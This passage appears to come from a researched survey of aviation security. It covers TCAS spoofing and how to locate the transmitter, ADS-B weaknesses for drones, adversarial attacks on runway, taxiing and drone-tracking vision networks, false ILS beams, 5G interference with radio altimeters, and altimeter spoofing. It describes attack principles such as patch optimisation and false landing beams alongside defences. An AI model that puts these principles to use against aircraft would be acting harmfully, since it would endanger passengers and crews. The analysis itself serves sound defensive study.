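The FAA's recordings and a description of the device could settle whether it sent false replies, but the FAA had published no explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper. Shepardson's 2026 Reuters article, *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still attributed the alerts to the Secret Service and the Navy. If the equipment did send false replies, CISA's judgement about conditions outside a laboratory was wrong within six weeks, even without a hostile attacker. Longo and colleagues briefed CISA, which was updating its advisory when their paper appeared.

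### Finding the transmitter

The broadcasts that aircraft send during resolution advisories can also help to locate a false transmitter. Longo and colleagues developed a method that begins with 1,000 guesses at its position, spread over the area that fits the first aircraft's report. Each later report changes the weight of every guess:

new weight = old weight × bearing fit × range fit

The bearing fit is highest when a guess lies within 6 degrees of the reported direction and falls almost to zero beyond 27 degrees, the largest error the TCAS standard permits. The range fit allows the transmitter to be farther away than reported, by as much as an early reply could shorten the reported distance. The program repeatedly replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones and moves the guesses slightly. It uses their weighted average as the estimated position.

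In simulations of the kind of attack that best matched Washington, the median error was 855 metres. In those simulations, 10% of reports had a completely wrong bearing, but about a third of the Washington bearings were outliers, so the error in practice could be larger. The method also assumes one stationary transmitter. In simulations with a moving transmitter, the median search area grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres, so investigators would at least be able to tell that the assumption was wrong.

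For Washington, the best estimate of the transmitter's location was about 890 metres from the centre of a restricted zone around the US Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. Conference slides by Longo and colleagues give a 94% probability that the transmitter was inside the zone. In their paper, however, the 94% compares the average probability density in the zone with that around the best estimate, so it is not the chance that the transmitter was in the zone.

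After two aircraft encounters, within 40 minutes of the first alert, the method would have narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres, though with only 33% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same formula gives a region of about 32 square kilometres, which could still have given investigators a place to start while the alerts continued. The location would not have shown who was responsible, and Longo and colleagues note that a foreign state could place a transmitter near a government site to direct suspicion there.

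Aircraft broadcast an intruder's range and bearing only when the intruder appears to have a Mode C transponder. For a Mode S intruder, they instead broadcast its address, which an attacker can invent. Longo and colleagues propose broadcasting the range and bearing of every threat, and for traffic advisories as well. Controllers would also need a system to use the data. *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all radio threats in real time.

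### Defences and ACAS X

Authentication would stop an outsider from faking a transponder's reply, but TCAS must accept any correctly addressed message. Changing this would require new equipment across the world's fleet. During the transition, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft without authentication. The Washington signals appeared to come from such an aircraft.

In their 2024 paper, Longo and colleagues preferred checks that each aircraft could make alone. One compares the reported altitude with the vertical angle at which the signal arrives. At Washington, a real intruder 370 metres away and 600 feet (183 metres) higher would have been about 30 degrees above the horizontal. A signal from the ground two kilometres away would have reached an aircraft at 1,200 feet from about 10 degrees below the horizontal. Another check measures the sender's closing speed from the Doppler effect,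 the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion, and tests whether it matches the changing range. An attacker would then have to imitate the signal's frequency as well as its timing.

ACAS X replaces the fixed alert rules of TCAS II with tables of decisions that engineers compute in advance from a model of possible encounters. It doesn't use the sensitivity setting that the disabling attack changes, so the attack doesn't affect it. It is still vulnerable to false aircraft. Longo and colleagues cited simulations in which attacks on ACAS X succeeded between 44% and 79% of the time and moved aircraft an average of 590 feet (180 metres) from their paths. They urged standards bodies not to let ACAS X rely solely on what other aircraft report about themselves. They expected TCAS II to remain in use for decades after ACAS X was introduced.

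### Drones that rely on ADS-B

Small drones often depend on that kind of report. In the United States, operators need FAA permission to fly drones beyond their own sight, and they must show how the drones will avoid other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that the permissions granted had mostly relied on ADS-B. Drone operators and other industry representatives considered it more effective than cameras, acoustic sensors or ground radar. Some thought combining it with other sensors could be safer, but the extra equipment adds weight.

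A drone that only receives ADS-B lacks the timing check that made TCAS hard to deceive, and with one receiver it can't use multilateration. A false aircraft like those Costin and Francillon created in 2012 could make it turn away or land. It is more dangerous if GNSS spoofing makes a real aircraft broadcast the wrong position, because the drone may stay on a collision course with it. A camera or radar could reveal either error, provided the drone doesn't automatically give ADS-B priority.

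In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would require drones flying beyond their operators' sight to detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA also plans standards for a two-way link between drones and other aircraft, but GAO found that it had not set clear responsibilities or technical milestones for developing the link. If the standards require it, a drone could use the link to measure its distance from another aircraft by timing that aircraft's replies, as TCAS does.

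## 2013 to 2026: adversarial attacks on learned aircraft vision

Adversarial examples can make software misinterpret a camera's images, although forged radio signals do not affect the camera. Two research groups described this weakness in 2013, and others have since tested it in software that finds runways, steers taxiing aircraft or makes drones follow a person. Most of this work was done on computers, and only a few experiments used printed objects and real cameras.

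### How an adversarial example works

A neural network f takes an image x and gives an answer f(x), such as the positions of a runway's four corners. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A loss function L measures how far an answer is from the correct one, y. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, describe an attack as a search for the change d that makes this loss as large as possible:

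maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here d contains the change to each pixel, and ε limits the size of d. The limit often applies to each pixel separately. Then, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, no pixel can change by more than 3% of the full range, which a person would hardly notice.

Such small changes can have a large effect because an attacker can coordinate them. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then change all the pixels accordingly. Random changes mostly cancel out. In a simple model where 128 pixels have equal influence, a coordinated change has about 11 times the effect of a typical random change of the same size.

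A white-box attack uses the target network's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights and must either try inputs and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on another network and hope it also works on the target.

A digital attack alters the image after the camera has taken it. On an aircraft, this would require access to the onboard computer or its data. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) that someone with such access could probably do more damage in other ways.

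A printed patch requires no access to the computer. It covers only a small part of the scene but can change that part completely, so the limit is on its area. However, the attacker doesn't control the camera. As an aircraft approaches, the patch grows in the image, its angle changes and the light may change too. A patch that works in one picture may fail in the next, so researchers optimise it for many conditions together:

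maximise the average of L(f(t(x, p)), y) over random transformations t

Each t places the patch p in the scene with a different size, angle or brightness. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

### What a runway camera sees

Much of the research on runway detection uses LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public image dataset that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues released in *LARD* (2023). The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, all generated from Google Earth. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 frames from videos of real landings. The task is to find one runway, and people have marked its four corners. The images show clear daylight, with nothing blocking the runway.

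*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to about 110,000 images from five sources, including two flight simulators. The collection covers airports with several runways and distances from 280 metres to 6 kilometres, but still only good weather. The paper describes a system that first draws a box around the runway, then looks for the runway's corners inside the box.

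The size of the runway in the image limits what an attacker can do. For a small object, the angle it covers is:

angle in radians = width / distance

A 45-metre-wide runway seen from 5 kilometres spans 0.52 degrees. A camera with 4,096 pixels spread evenly across 60 degrees has about 68 pixels per degree, so the runway is about 35 pixels wide and a 5-metre object is about 4 pixels wide. The LARD 2.0 images have 1,024 pixels across the same angle, so the runway is about 9 pixels wide and the object about 1 pixel.

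Four pixels can't show a detailed pattern, so a small patch is unlikely to work at long range. A large false marking could still matter, because small errors have large effects at this range. If the software judges distance from the runway's width, misjudging a 35-pixel width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 140 metres.

At 500 metres the same 5-metre object is about 39 pixels wide. But an aircraft on a 3-degree descent sees the ground at a shallow angle, which compresses lengths along the runway to about a twentieth, so a flat patch 5 metres long would be only about 2 pixels high. An upright board would avoid this but be easier for people to notice. At 80 metres per second the aircraft covers those 500 metres in about 6 seconds, which leaves little time for the patch to work or for the crew to correct an error. A taxiing aircraft is much more exposed, since it moves slowly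 and its camera is only metres from the markings.

### Digital tests of runway detectors

In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), Li, Angelov and colleagues digitally attacked LARD images with seven published methods. These methods normally use the network's weights, which would make the attacks white-box, but Li and colleagues do not state what the attacker knew. The network estimated six values for the aircraft's position and orientation, and the researchers averaged its error over all six.

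The defence combined adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, with federated learning, in which several participants train a shared network without exchanging their images. Five simulated participants each had 2,800 images and sent a central server only their updates to the network.

On attacked synthetic images, the undefended network had an average error of 52.5%. Adversarial training alone reduced this to 31.6%, and the full system to 21.4%. On attacked frames from real landings, the full system reduced the error from 59.1% to 29.0%. Without an attack, its errors were 19.5% on synthetic images and 26.3% on real ones.

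The defended network therefore lost only about two percentage points to the attacks on synthetic images. But the researchers used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the result does not show how the network would handle a new attack method. They also gave no error for the undefended network on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the 52.5% came from the attack and how much from the network's ordinary mistakes.

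Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested changes that could occur in flight by digitally rotating LARD 2.0 images, as if the aircraft had rolled, and changing their contrast. YOLOv8-Pose, a publicly available type of detector, found the runway corners, and a geometric program used them to calculate the aircraft's position. The median position error was already about 200 metres on unaltered images.

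The study compared three ways to find the combination of roll and contrast that caused the largest error. The white-box method followed the direction in which the error increased, but it often got stuck at a combination only slightly worse than its neighbours, and it performed less well than picking combinations at random. A black-box method that divided up the whole range and searched the most promising parts did best. With up to 10 degrees of roll and moderate contrast changes, it pushed the median error above 1,000 metres in two seconds per image, while the white-box method stayed at around 500 metres. Testing with a standard white-box attack can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

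The 1,000-metre figure needs care because Theau and Ducoffe counted a failure to find the runway as an error of 5,000 metres, although a system that reports no position is less dangerous than one that reports a false position. They also found that, at a roll of about 15 degrees, the detector failed on nearly all images from within 2.6 kilometres. LARD 2.0 allows only 10 degrees of roll that close to the runway, so the detector had probably seen few such images in training.

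### Stress tests of TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing taxiing system. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the right wing, and a separate control program steers.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator without any attacker. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position across about 4,000 runs. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It succeeded in 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9%.

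The network performed poorly in early morning light and where another runway crossed the one it was following. It also made errors on clear afternoons, even though the markings were easy to see. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and the afternoon errors disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. The control program passed every case it had failed when they gave it the true position instead of the network's estimate, so the network was at fault.

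Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82% or 83%. A version trained with a larger share of images from around the intersection and the start of the runway reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, but it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead trained the 82% network further with added images of the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%.

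Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a similar but much smaller network with a simulated white-box attack. The network received one image per second, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A verification program used the network's weights to calculate the image change that would turn the aircraft most sharply left or right. A search program then looked for a sequence of these changes that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre of the taxiway.

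When each pixel could change by up to 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no way to do this. At 2.8% it succeeded after 26 images, and at 4% after 11. At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft constantly to the left failed, but turning it first right and then sharply left worked. Random changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres off centre, even though the researchers tried 5,000 for each image and used the strongest.

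The successful attack darkened the taxiway's edge lines and made the aircraft cross the centreline in a gap between two dashes, where the network had few other cues. Worn paint might cause a similar error without an attacker, so a white-box test can also reveal ordinary weaknesses.

*VeriX* (2022) applied formal verification, which is mathematical proof about a program's behaviour, to a TaxiNet network. The method looks for the pixels that matter most in an image and proves that, while those stay fixed, changes of up to 5% to the others can't move the estimate beyond a chosen tolerance. This is compatible with the failure at 2.8% found by Julian and colleagues, who could change every pixel and let errors build up over many images.

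*SAVER* (2024) added random noise to the images in a simulation where the aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing, with at least 90% probability, and it failed to meet this requirement. The requirement was much stricter than the 10-metre limit in the earlier test, so random noise could cause a failure more easily. The test needed 381 runs to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

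### Printed patches seen from the air

Few physical tests have been done from the air, and the main ones used cameras looking down at cars. Hartnett and colleagues had a drone film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They made patches using the weights of four versions of a detector and tested every patch on all four, giving both white-box and black-box results. They found the printed patches "entirely ineffective" and concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated. Bright sun, dust and trees changed how the patches looked. The researchers caution that they explored only a few possible settings and judged some results by eye.

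Woo and Lee report a different result for white-box patches filmed from about 40 and 60 metres. A patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof cut the detector's average confidence score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips around the car cut it only to between 43% and 75%. The strips had been more effective in digital tests, so such tests may not predict which attack works best outdoors.

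Simply covering part of the car also lowers the score. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced it by 29%, compared with 73% for an optimised patch. The outdoor results may come from an earlier study. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to an earlier work, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment with the same two placements that reduced scores by 25% to 85%.

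Distance probably explains part of the disagreement, since the Jeep was at least twice as far from the camera, but the detectors and images also differed. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues also treat scale as a limit on patches and designed semitransparent ones to overcome it (*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, 2024). Simulated tests have a further problem, according to *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing patches in different light, weather and camera movements. If software pastes a patch into each frame, an error of a couple of pixels can make the patch look very different from one frame to the next, whereas a real patch stays the same.

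### Drones and traffic detection

The clearest physical attack on an aircraft's own vision is *FlyTrap* (2025), which targeted drones that follow a person. Such a drone judges distance partly by how large its target looks. If the tracker mistakes a small part of a pattern for the whole target, the target seems to have shrunk, and the drone flies closer to make it look the right size again. For a simple controller that keeps the apparent width constant:

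new distance = old distance × (width tracked / true width)

If the tracker locks onto an area a quarter as wide as the person, the drone closes to a quarter of its original distance.

The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella and tested it on three commercial drones, flying each one ten times. They did not have the manufacturers' tracking software, so this was a physical black-box attack. In one flight, the drone was 5.3 metres above the ground, descending at 2.5 metres per second while flying forward at 5 metres per second. They showed that a person could bring a drone close enough to catch it in a net or knock it down. The attacker has an advantage because the drone is close to its target and flies closer as the attack works.

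*Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposes mounting a patch on another drone, which could carry it to any point in the target's view. The researchers compared three ways to optimise both the pattern and its position in the image. The study was digital, and such optimisation normally requires white-box access to the target's model.

Published attacks on camera-guided drone landing are hard to find, and there appears to be none on a learned detect and avoid system. Research on these systems has concentrated on how well they perform when nobody is attacking them. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a system in which a neural network finds other aircraft in the image and a controller based on ACAS X orders a climb or descent. *AVOIDDS* (2023) provides images and a simulator for testing such detectors in different conditions. Older methods struggled to find aircraft below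 the horizon, against the cluttered ground.

An attack could hide a real aircraft from the detector or make it report one that isn't there. A light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan would be about 20 pixels wide at 2 kilometres in the 4,096-pixel camera, so a pattern on its wing would cover few pixels. The pilot would also have little reason to hide the aircraft from a drone that might hit it. A patch on a small drone is more plausible, but only at short range.

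### Defences and their limits

Adversarial training is the most direct defence, but it may not protect against attacks that differ from those in the training data. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a detector called Ad_YOLO+. In drone simulations, the detector reduced the success rate even of attacks that adapted to the defence.

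Formal bounds can rule out every attack of a given kind. For one image x, a proof may establish that:

if ‖d‖ ≤ δ, then |f(x + d) − f(x)| < τ

No change within the limit δ can then move the answer by τ or more. But the proof applies only to that image and that limit, and a printed patch usually exceeds the limit because it changes some pixels completely. Verification is also difficult for large networks, which is one reason Julian and colleagues reduced their images to 128 pixels.

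Another kind of bound limits how fast the error can grow as conditions change. If the position error is 200 metres at zero roll and can't grow by more than 100 metres per degree, it can't exceed 1,000 metres within 8 degrees of zero. Theau and Ducoffe's search method assumes that such a limit exists but doesn't require its value. After ten rounds, it had ruled out over 80% of the range as the likely location of the worst case, leaving less for a slower, exact method to check. The search alone doesn't prove safety, and its assumption fails if the detector suddenly switches to a different runway.

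Monitoring the network's uncertainty can catch some errors during flight. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to estimate both the runway's corners and the likely error in each. They then adapted RAIM, the consistency check from satellite navigation. Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so there are two spare measurements for the check. The program calculates the best position, works out where the corners should appear from there, and adds up the differences:

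test value = sum of (difference / expected error)²

When the researchers moved the far end of the runway 184 metres closer, the test values rose well above normal because no aircraft position could fit the altered corners.

Valentin and colleagues did not test the check against an attack. It has the same weakness as RAIM. If an attack moves all four corners to where they would appear from a different position, the differences stay small and the false position passes. An attacker might also raise the expected errors, which come from the same network. A 10-pixel difference adds 100 to the test value if the expected error is 1 pixel, but only 1 if it is 10 pixels.

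Checking the camera against other sensors is harder to defeat, because the attacker must deceive them all in matching ways. An inertial system or satellite receiver could easily expose an error of 1,000 metres on approach, but it may miss the 1.5-metre error that would violate Boeing's taxiing requirement. The check is also weaker when satellite signals are unavailable and vision is the backup.

Airports could also make markings easier for software to recognise. Salman and colleagues reversed the usual attack by looking for patterns that reduce a network's error. In tests on general images degraded by effects such as blur and noise, a patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. In a drone simulator, a landing pad with an optimised pattern made landings more reliable in bad weather. These tests involved no attacker, and anyone could copy such a pattern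 to make a false landing pad. Runway markings are also standardised, so a pattern designed for one network would be difficult to introduce.

### Attackers or ordinary conditions?

The main reason to treat these attacks as a real hazard is that a network can handle thousands of random disturbances and still fail on one chosen deliberately, so normal testing may miss the danger. Many systems also build on public detectors and images, which an attacker can use to prepare. *FlyTrap* shows that an attack can work on products whose software the attacker has never seen.

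Fremont and colleagues argued that failures caused by light and shadow could easily occur in the real world, unlike attacks on individual pixels. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) likewise searched a simulated landing system for conditions that would make it violate its requirements, without assuming that anyone had altered the image. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that a patch should be compared with simpler sabotage, such as covering a sign.

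For airliners, the evidence so far suggests that ordinary operating conditions deserve more attention than deliberate attacks. TaxiNet failed in 45% of runs without an attacker. In tests by Li and colleagues, switching from synthetic to real images raised the defended network's error by about seven percentage points, while the attacks raised it by two. Neither version of LARD covers bad weather, so its results can't show how well detectors perform in fog or heavy rain, or with snow on the runway. For small drones that follow people at close range, deliberate attacks already deserve as much attention as the weather.

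There appears to be no public record of an adversarial attack on the vision system of an aircraft in service. The drones in *FlyTrap* were commercial products, but the researchers flew them in their own tests. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because few crewed aircraft yet depend on learned vision, and investigators could mistake a successful attack for an ordinary detection error.

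## 2019 to 2026: landing beams, radio altimeters and 5G networks

Cameras that find the runway are still mostly experimental. Airliners landing in poor visibility depend on the instrument landing system (ILS) and the radio altimeter, neither of which authenticates the signals it receives. Researchers have misled ILS receivers with false beams in the laboratory, but the main dispute over radio altimeters has been about accidental interference from mobile phone networks.

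### False landing beams

Each ILS beam carries two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. An aircraft on the correct path receives both equally. To the left of the centreline the 90-hertz tone is stronger, and to the right the 150-hertz tone is. The receiver moves a needle in the cockpit according to the difference:

deflection ∝ strength of 90 Hz tone − strength of 150 Hz tone

The glide slope uses the same method vertically. A much stronger false signal overpowers the real tones, so the needle shows the difference the attacker chose.

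Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, using two handheld aviation receivers and a flight simulator. One software-defined radio transmitted the airport's signal and another the false one, through cables or in a shielded laboratory. With a constant false signal, the needle would not have responded to steering, which might have made a pilot suspicious, so the team updated the false signal as the simulated aircraft moved. They saw no abrupt changes in the readings.

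The simulator's automatic landing system made five landings at each setting. When the false centreline was off by 0.5 degrees, the aircraft touched down about 18 metres to one side. At 1.5 degrees, it was about 52 metres off. On a runway 45 metres wide, an 18-metre error puts the middle of the aircraft 4.5 metres from the edge. These results fit simple geometry:

sideways error = distance from the localizer × tan(angle)

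At two kilometres from the localizer, half a degree gives about 17 metres.

A false glide path of 2.9 degrees instead of 3 made the aircraft land almost 800 metres beyond the touchdown zone. This is harder to explain, because two paths that reach the runway at the same point and differ by 0.1 degrees are less than 2 metres apart a kilometre before it. The result may depend on how the simulator's autopilot behaves near the ground, so it is weaker evidence about real airliners than the sideways errors are.

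### Would anyone notice?

Airports monitor their ILS signals, and the system normally shuts down or alerts controllers if a beam drifts too far. But Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, point out that these monitors check for faults in the airport's own signal. There is too little public information to tell whether they would detect a false signal.

Pilots can also compare their height with the approach chart and look at the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white on the correct descent path and four white if the aircraft is much too high. If a false signal moves the apparent touchdown point one kilometre along the runway, a 3-degree path becomes 52 metres higher all the way down. Smith and colleagues thought pilots might accept this difference far from the airport but would probably notice it once below the clouds. A height check would not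 reveal a sideways error, although a satellite position might.

*On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) argues that an attacker would have to deceive several systems at once to go undetected. The attacker would also have to be near the aircraft, and *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, 2022) notes that an attacker this close could be caught.

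These checks are weakest in fog. On the least demanding category of ILS approach, pilots must abandon the landing 60 metres above the ground if they can't see the runway, but on the most demanding they may continue to 15 metres or lower, which leaves little time to correct an error. Sathaye and colleagues expected attacks to have the worst consequences on these low-visibility approaches and to cause mainly disruption on others.

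*Wireless attacks on aircraft instrument landing systems* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, reports that the pilot and the security expert consulted by the researchers thought a crash unlikely in most cases, because pilots train for ILS faults. The study used no real aircraft and did not test how pilots would react, but it showed that the receivers could not distinguish a false beam from a real one. Authentication alone would not solve this, because an attacker could replay genuine signals (meaconing).

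### How a radio altimeter measures height

A common type of radio altimeter transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily, then compares the echo from the ground with the signal it is sending at that moment. The echo left the aircraft earlier, so its frequency is lower. The greater the height, the longer the delay and the larger the difference. For an aircraft in level flight:

h = c · Δf / (2s)

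Here h is the height, c the speed of light, Δf the frequency difference and s the rate at which the transmitted frequency rises. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every millisecond, then at a height of 150 metres the echo takes one microsecond to return and is 10 kilohertz lower than the outgoing signal. At 15 metres the difference is 1 kilohertz.

Automatic landing systems use the radio altimeter's height reading to decide when to raise the nose and reduce power. Terrain warning systems use it to detect rising ground, and TCAS uses it to stop giving resolution advisories near the ground. On some aircraft, including the Boeing 787, it also affects whether the thrust reversers and spoilers, which help the aircraft stop, deploy after touchdown.

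A wrong height reading can therefore make several systems act at the wrong time. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 indicated that the aircraft was on the ground when it was about 600 metres up. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, and the aircraft stalled and crashed near Amsterdam, killing nine people. Interference was not involved, but the US pilots' union ALPA later cited the crash to show that a wrong reading well above the runway can be dangerous.

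Most airliners carry two or three altimeters. That protects them when one unit fails, but interference from outside can affect all of them together.

### How a neighbouring signal interferes

Radio altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. Their receivers are very sensitive because the echoes are faint, and manufacturers designed older models when the neighbouring frequencies carried mostly weak satellite signals. A strong transmitter nearby can overload the receiver if its main signal, which is outside the altimeter's band, gets through the filter. The transmitter may also interfere by leaking a little power into the band itself.

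A better filter on the aircraft helps with the first problem but not the second, because a filter that blocked the leakage would also block the echo. Only the transmitter's operator can reduce the leakage.

### The 5G dispute

In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US radio spectrum, opened the lower C-band (3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz) to high-powered mobile networks. That October RTCA, which develops aviation standards, concluded that 5G transmitters in that band posed a major risk of harmful interference to radio altimeters on all types of civil aircraft.

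CTIA, the wireless industry's association, objected that RTCA had combined several unlikely worst cases in one analysis. It also pointed to dozens of countries where 5G networks used similar frequencies without known harm to aircraft. Aviation groups replied that many of those networks used lower power or frequencies farther from the altimeter band.

The FAA sided with the aviation groups and, in December 2021, prohibited automatic landings and other low-visibility operations wherever it had issued a notice of 5G interference. Verizon and AT&T postponed their launch twice. They switched on their networks on 19 January 2022 but left many transmitters near airports off. Several foreign airlines briefly cancelled flights to the United States.

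According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026), a directive of May 2023 extended the restrictions to the whole contiguous United States from July for aircraft whose altimeters could not tolerate the signals. From February 2024, airlines could no longer fly such aircraft there. The FAA estimated that almost 7,000 of about 8,000 affected US aircraft already had suitable equipment. Of the rest, it expected about 820 to add filters, at roughly $14,000 each, and 180 to replace their altimeters, at up to $120,000 per aircraft.

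Verizon, AT&T and 19 other licence holders also agreed to limit their power and leakage until January 2028. These limits make it hard to tell who was right about the risk to altimeters. By early 2023 the FAA had about 100 reports of altimeter problems in which it could not rule out 5G as the cause. One commenter on a later FAA proposal argued that no systemic interference had occurred and that the existing measures were enough. But the networks have never operated near airports at the full power that the 2020 rules allowed, so the lack of accidents does not show that older altimeters could have tolerated it.

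Canada had stricter limits, including zones around airports where 5G transmitters could not operate. It removed those zones on 1 July 2026, so the FAA applied similar restrictions to US aircraft flying there. In October the FAA proposed limits for helicopters too, according to *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* (Walsh, 2026).

### The July 2026 rules

The next expansion brings mobile signals closer to the altimeter band. A July 2025 law requires the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz, the upper C-band, by 4 July 2027. The FCC adopted its order, *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), on 22 July 2026, with one commissioner dissenting in part. The order offers 160 megahertz, from 3.98 to 4.14 gigahertz, which leaves 60 megahertz between the new networks and the altimeter band. LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework,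 Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026) gives 27 April 2027 as the tentative start of the auction.

The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a final rule released with the FCC order, requires better altimeters in the contiguous United States. US airlines must have them by 30 December 2030, one day before the new networks can start. The same date applies to foreign airlines' aircraft with at least 30 passenger seats or a payload above 7,500 pounds (3,400 kilograms). Other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. Some of these aircraft will fly among the new signals with old altimeters for almost four years, and the FAA may restrict their operations.

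The FAA based its safety analysis on an altimeter 35 feet (10.7 metres) from a transmitter. Power spreads over a sphere, so at distance r:

power density = P / (4πr²)

The FCC permits an effective power of about 3,200 watts per megahertz, half in each polarisation (orientation of the radio wave). For P = 1,600 watts, the power density is about 1.1 watts per square metre per megahertz. The FAA multiplies this by four as a safety margin, to get 4.4. The new altimeters must tolerate 8.9 at the nearest mobile frequency, about twice as much.

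The margin for leakage into the altimeter band is smaller. The FCC limits this leakage to less than one two-billionth of the permitted main power. When the FAA adds its safety margin and an allowance for several transmitters to that limit, the total exactly equals the leakage an altimeter must tolerate. The FCC also tightened the leakage limit for existing lower C-band transmitters.

CTIA agreed with aviation groups on nearly all the technical questions, but not on the distance to assume between an aircraft and a transmitter. It proposed 300 feet horizontally, where the signal would be about 73 times weaker than at 35 feet. The FAA refused because helicopters can pass much closer to a transmitter, and because terrain warnings have to work even when an aircraft is somewhere it should not be. CTIA also cited a survey of nearly 12,500 towers, 88% of which had only one base station. The FAA replied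 that it knew of over 230 places with three transmitters. As in 2020, the disagreement was over whether to plan for typical conditions or the worst case. The FAA's choice is easier to defend for equipment that can contribute to a crash, although it makes the upgrade more demanding.

The FAA estimates that replacing the altimeters will cost $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion. The National Business Aviation Association's *Government-Industry Collaboration Key to Workable Radio Altimeter Mandate* puts the number to replace at 58,500. Winning bidders will pay for rebates to US aircraft owners, but foreign operators must pay for their own equipment. In October, the FCC was still proposing details of the rebates (Ryan, 2026, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*).

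A weakness of the timetable is that the industry standard for the new altimeters is not due until March 2027. Europe's aviation regulator warned that equipment built only to the FAA's limits might need replacing again. The FAA decided that waiting for the standard would endanger the 2030 deadline. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon said in June 2026 that they were prepared to extend their voluntary limits until the new networks are allowed to start.

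Aircraft owners want to upgrade their altimeters only once, but mobile networks may also expand into frequencies above the altimeter band. The FAA set tolerance limits there too, but it can't guarantee that they will suit networks not yet defined. *Carriers, Aviation at Odds on WRC Positions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the mobile and aviation industries were already divided over the US position for the 2027 world radio conference in Shanghai.

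### Deliberate false heights

Unlike a 5G transmitter, a spoofer would imitate the altimeter's echo. It would also ignore the FCC's limits and transmit in the altimeter's own band, where filters do not help.

Smith and colleagues described a spoofing attack on radio altimeters in 2019. A false echo whose delay shrinks too quickly would make the ground seem to rise towards the aircraft, setting off the terrain warning system's "pull up" alarm. GPS spoofing can also cause false terrain warnings, but it does so by falsifying the aircraft's position rather than its height. The attacker would need equipment under the approach path and would have to predict the timing of the altimeter's sweep. The researchers triggered the alarm in a simulator to observe the pilots and transmitted no signal, so they did not show that the attack would deceive a real altimeter.

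Many car radars also measure distance with a swept frequency, so attacks on them provide some evidence about radio altimeters. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) describes a working device that made a car's radar detect a vehicle that appeared to brake or accelerate. In *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, Graff and Humphreys (2023) found that matching an unfamiliar radar's signal is difficult, partly because car radars sweep so fast. They tested their own method only in simulation. Altimeters use much lower frequencies and different sweeps, so neither study shows how hard it would be to deceive an altimeter.

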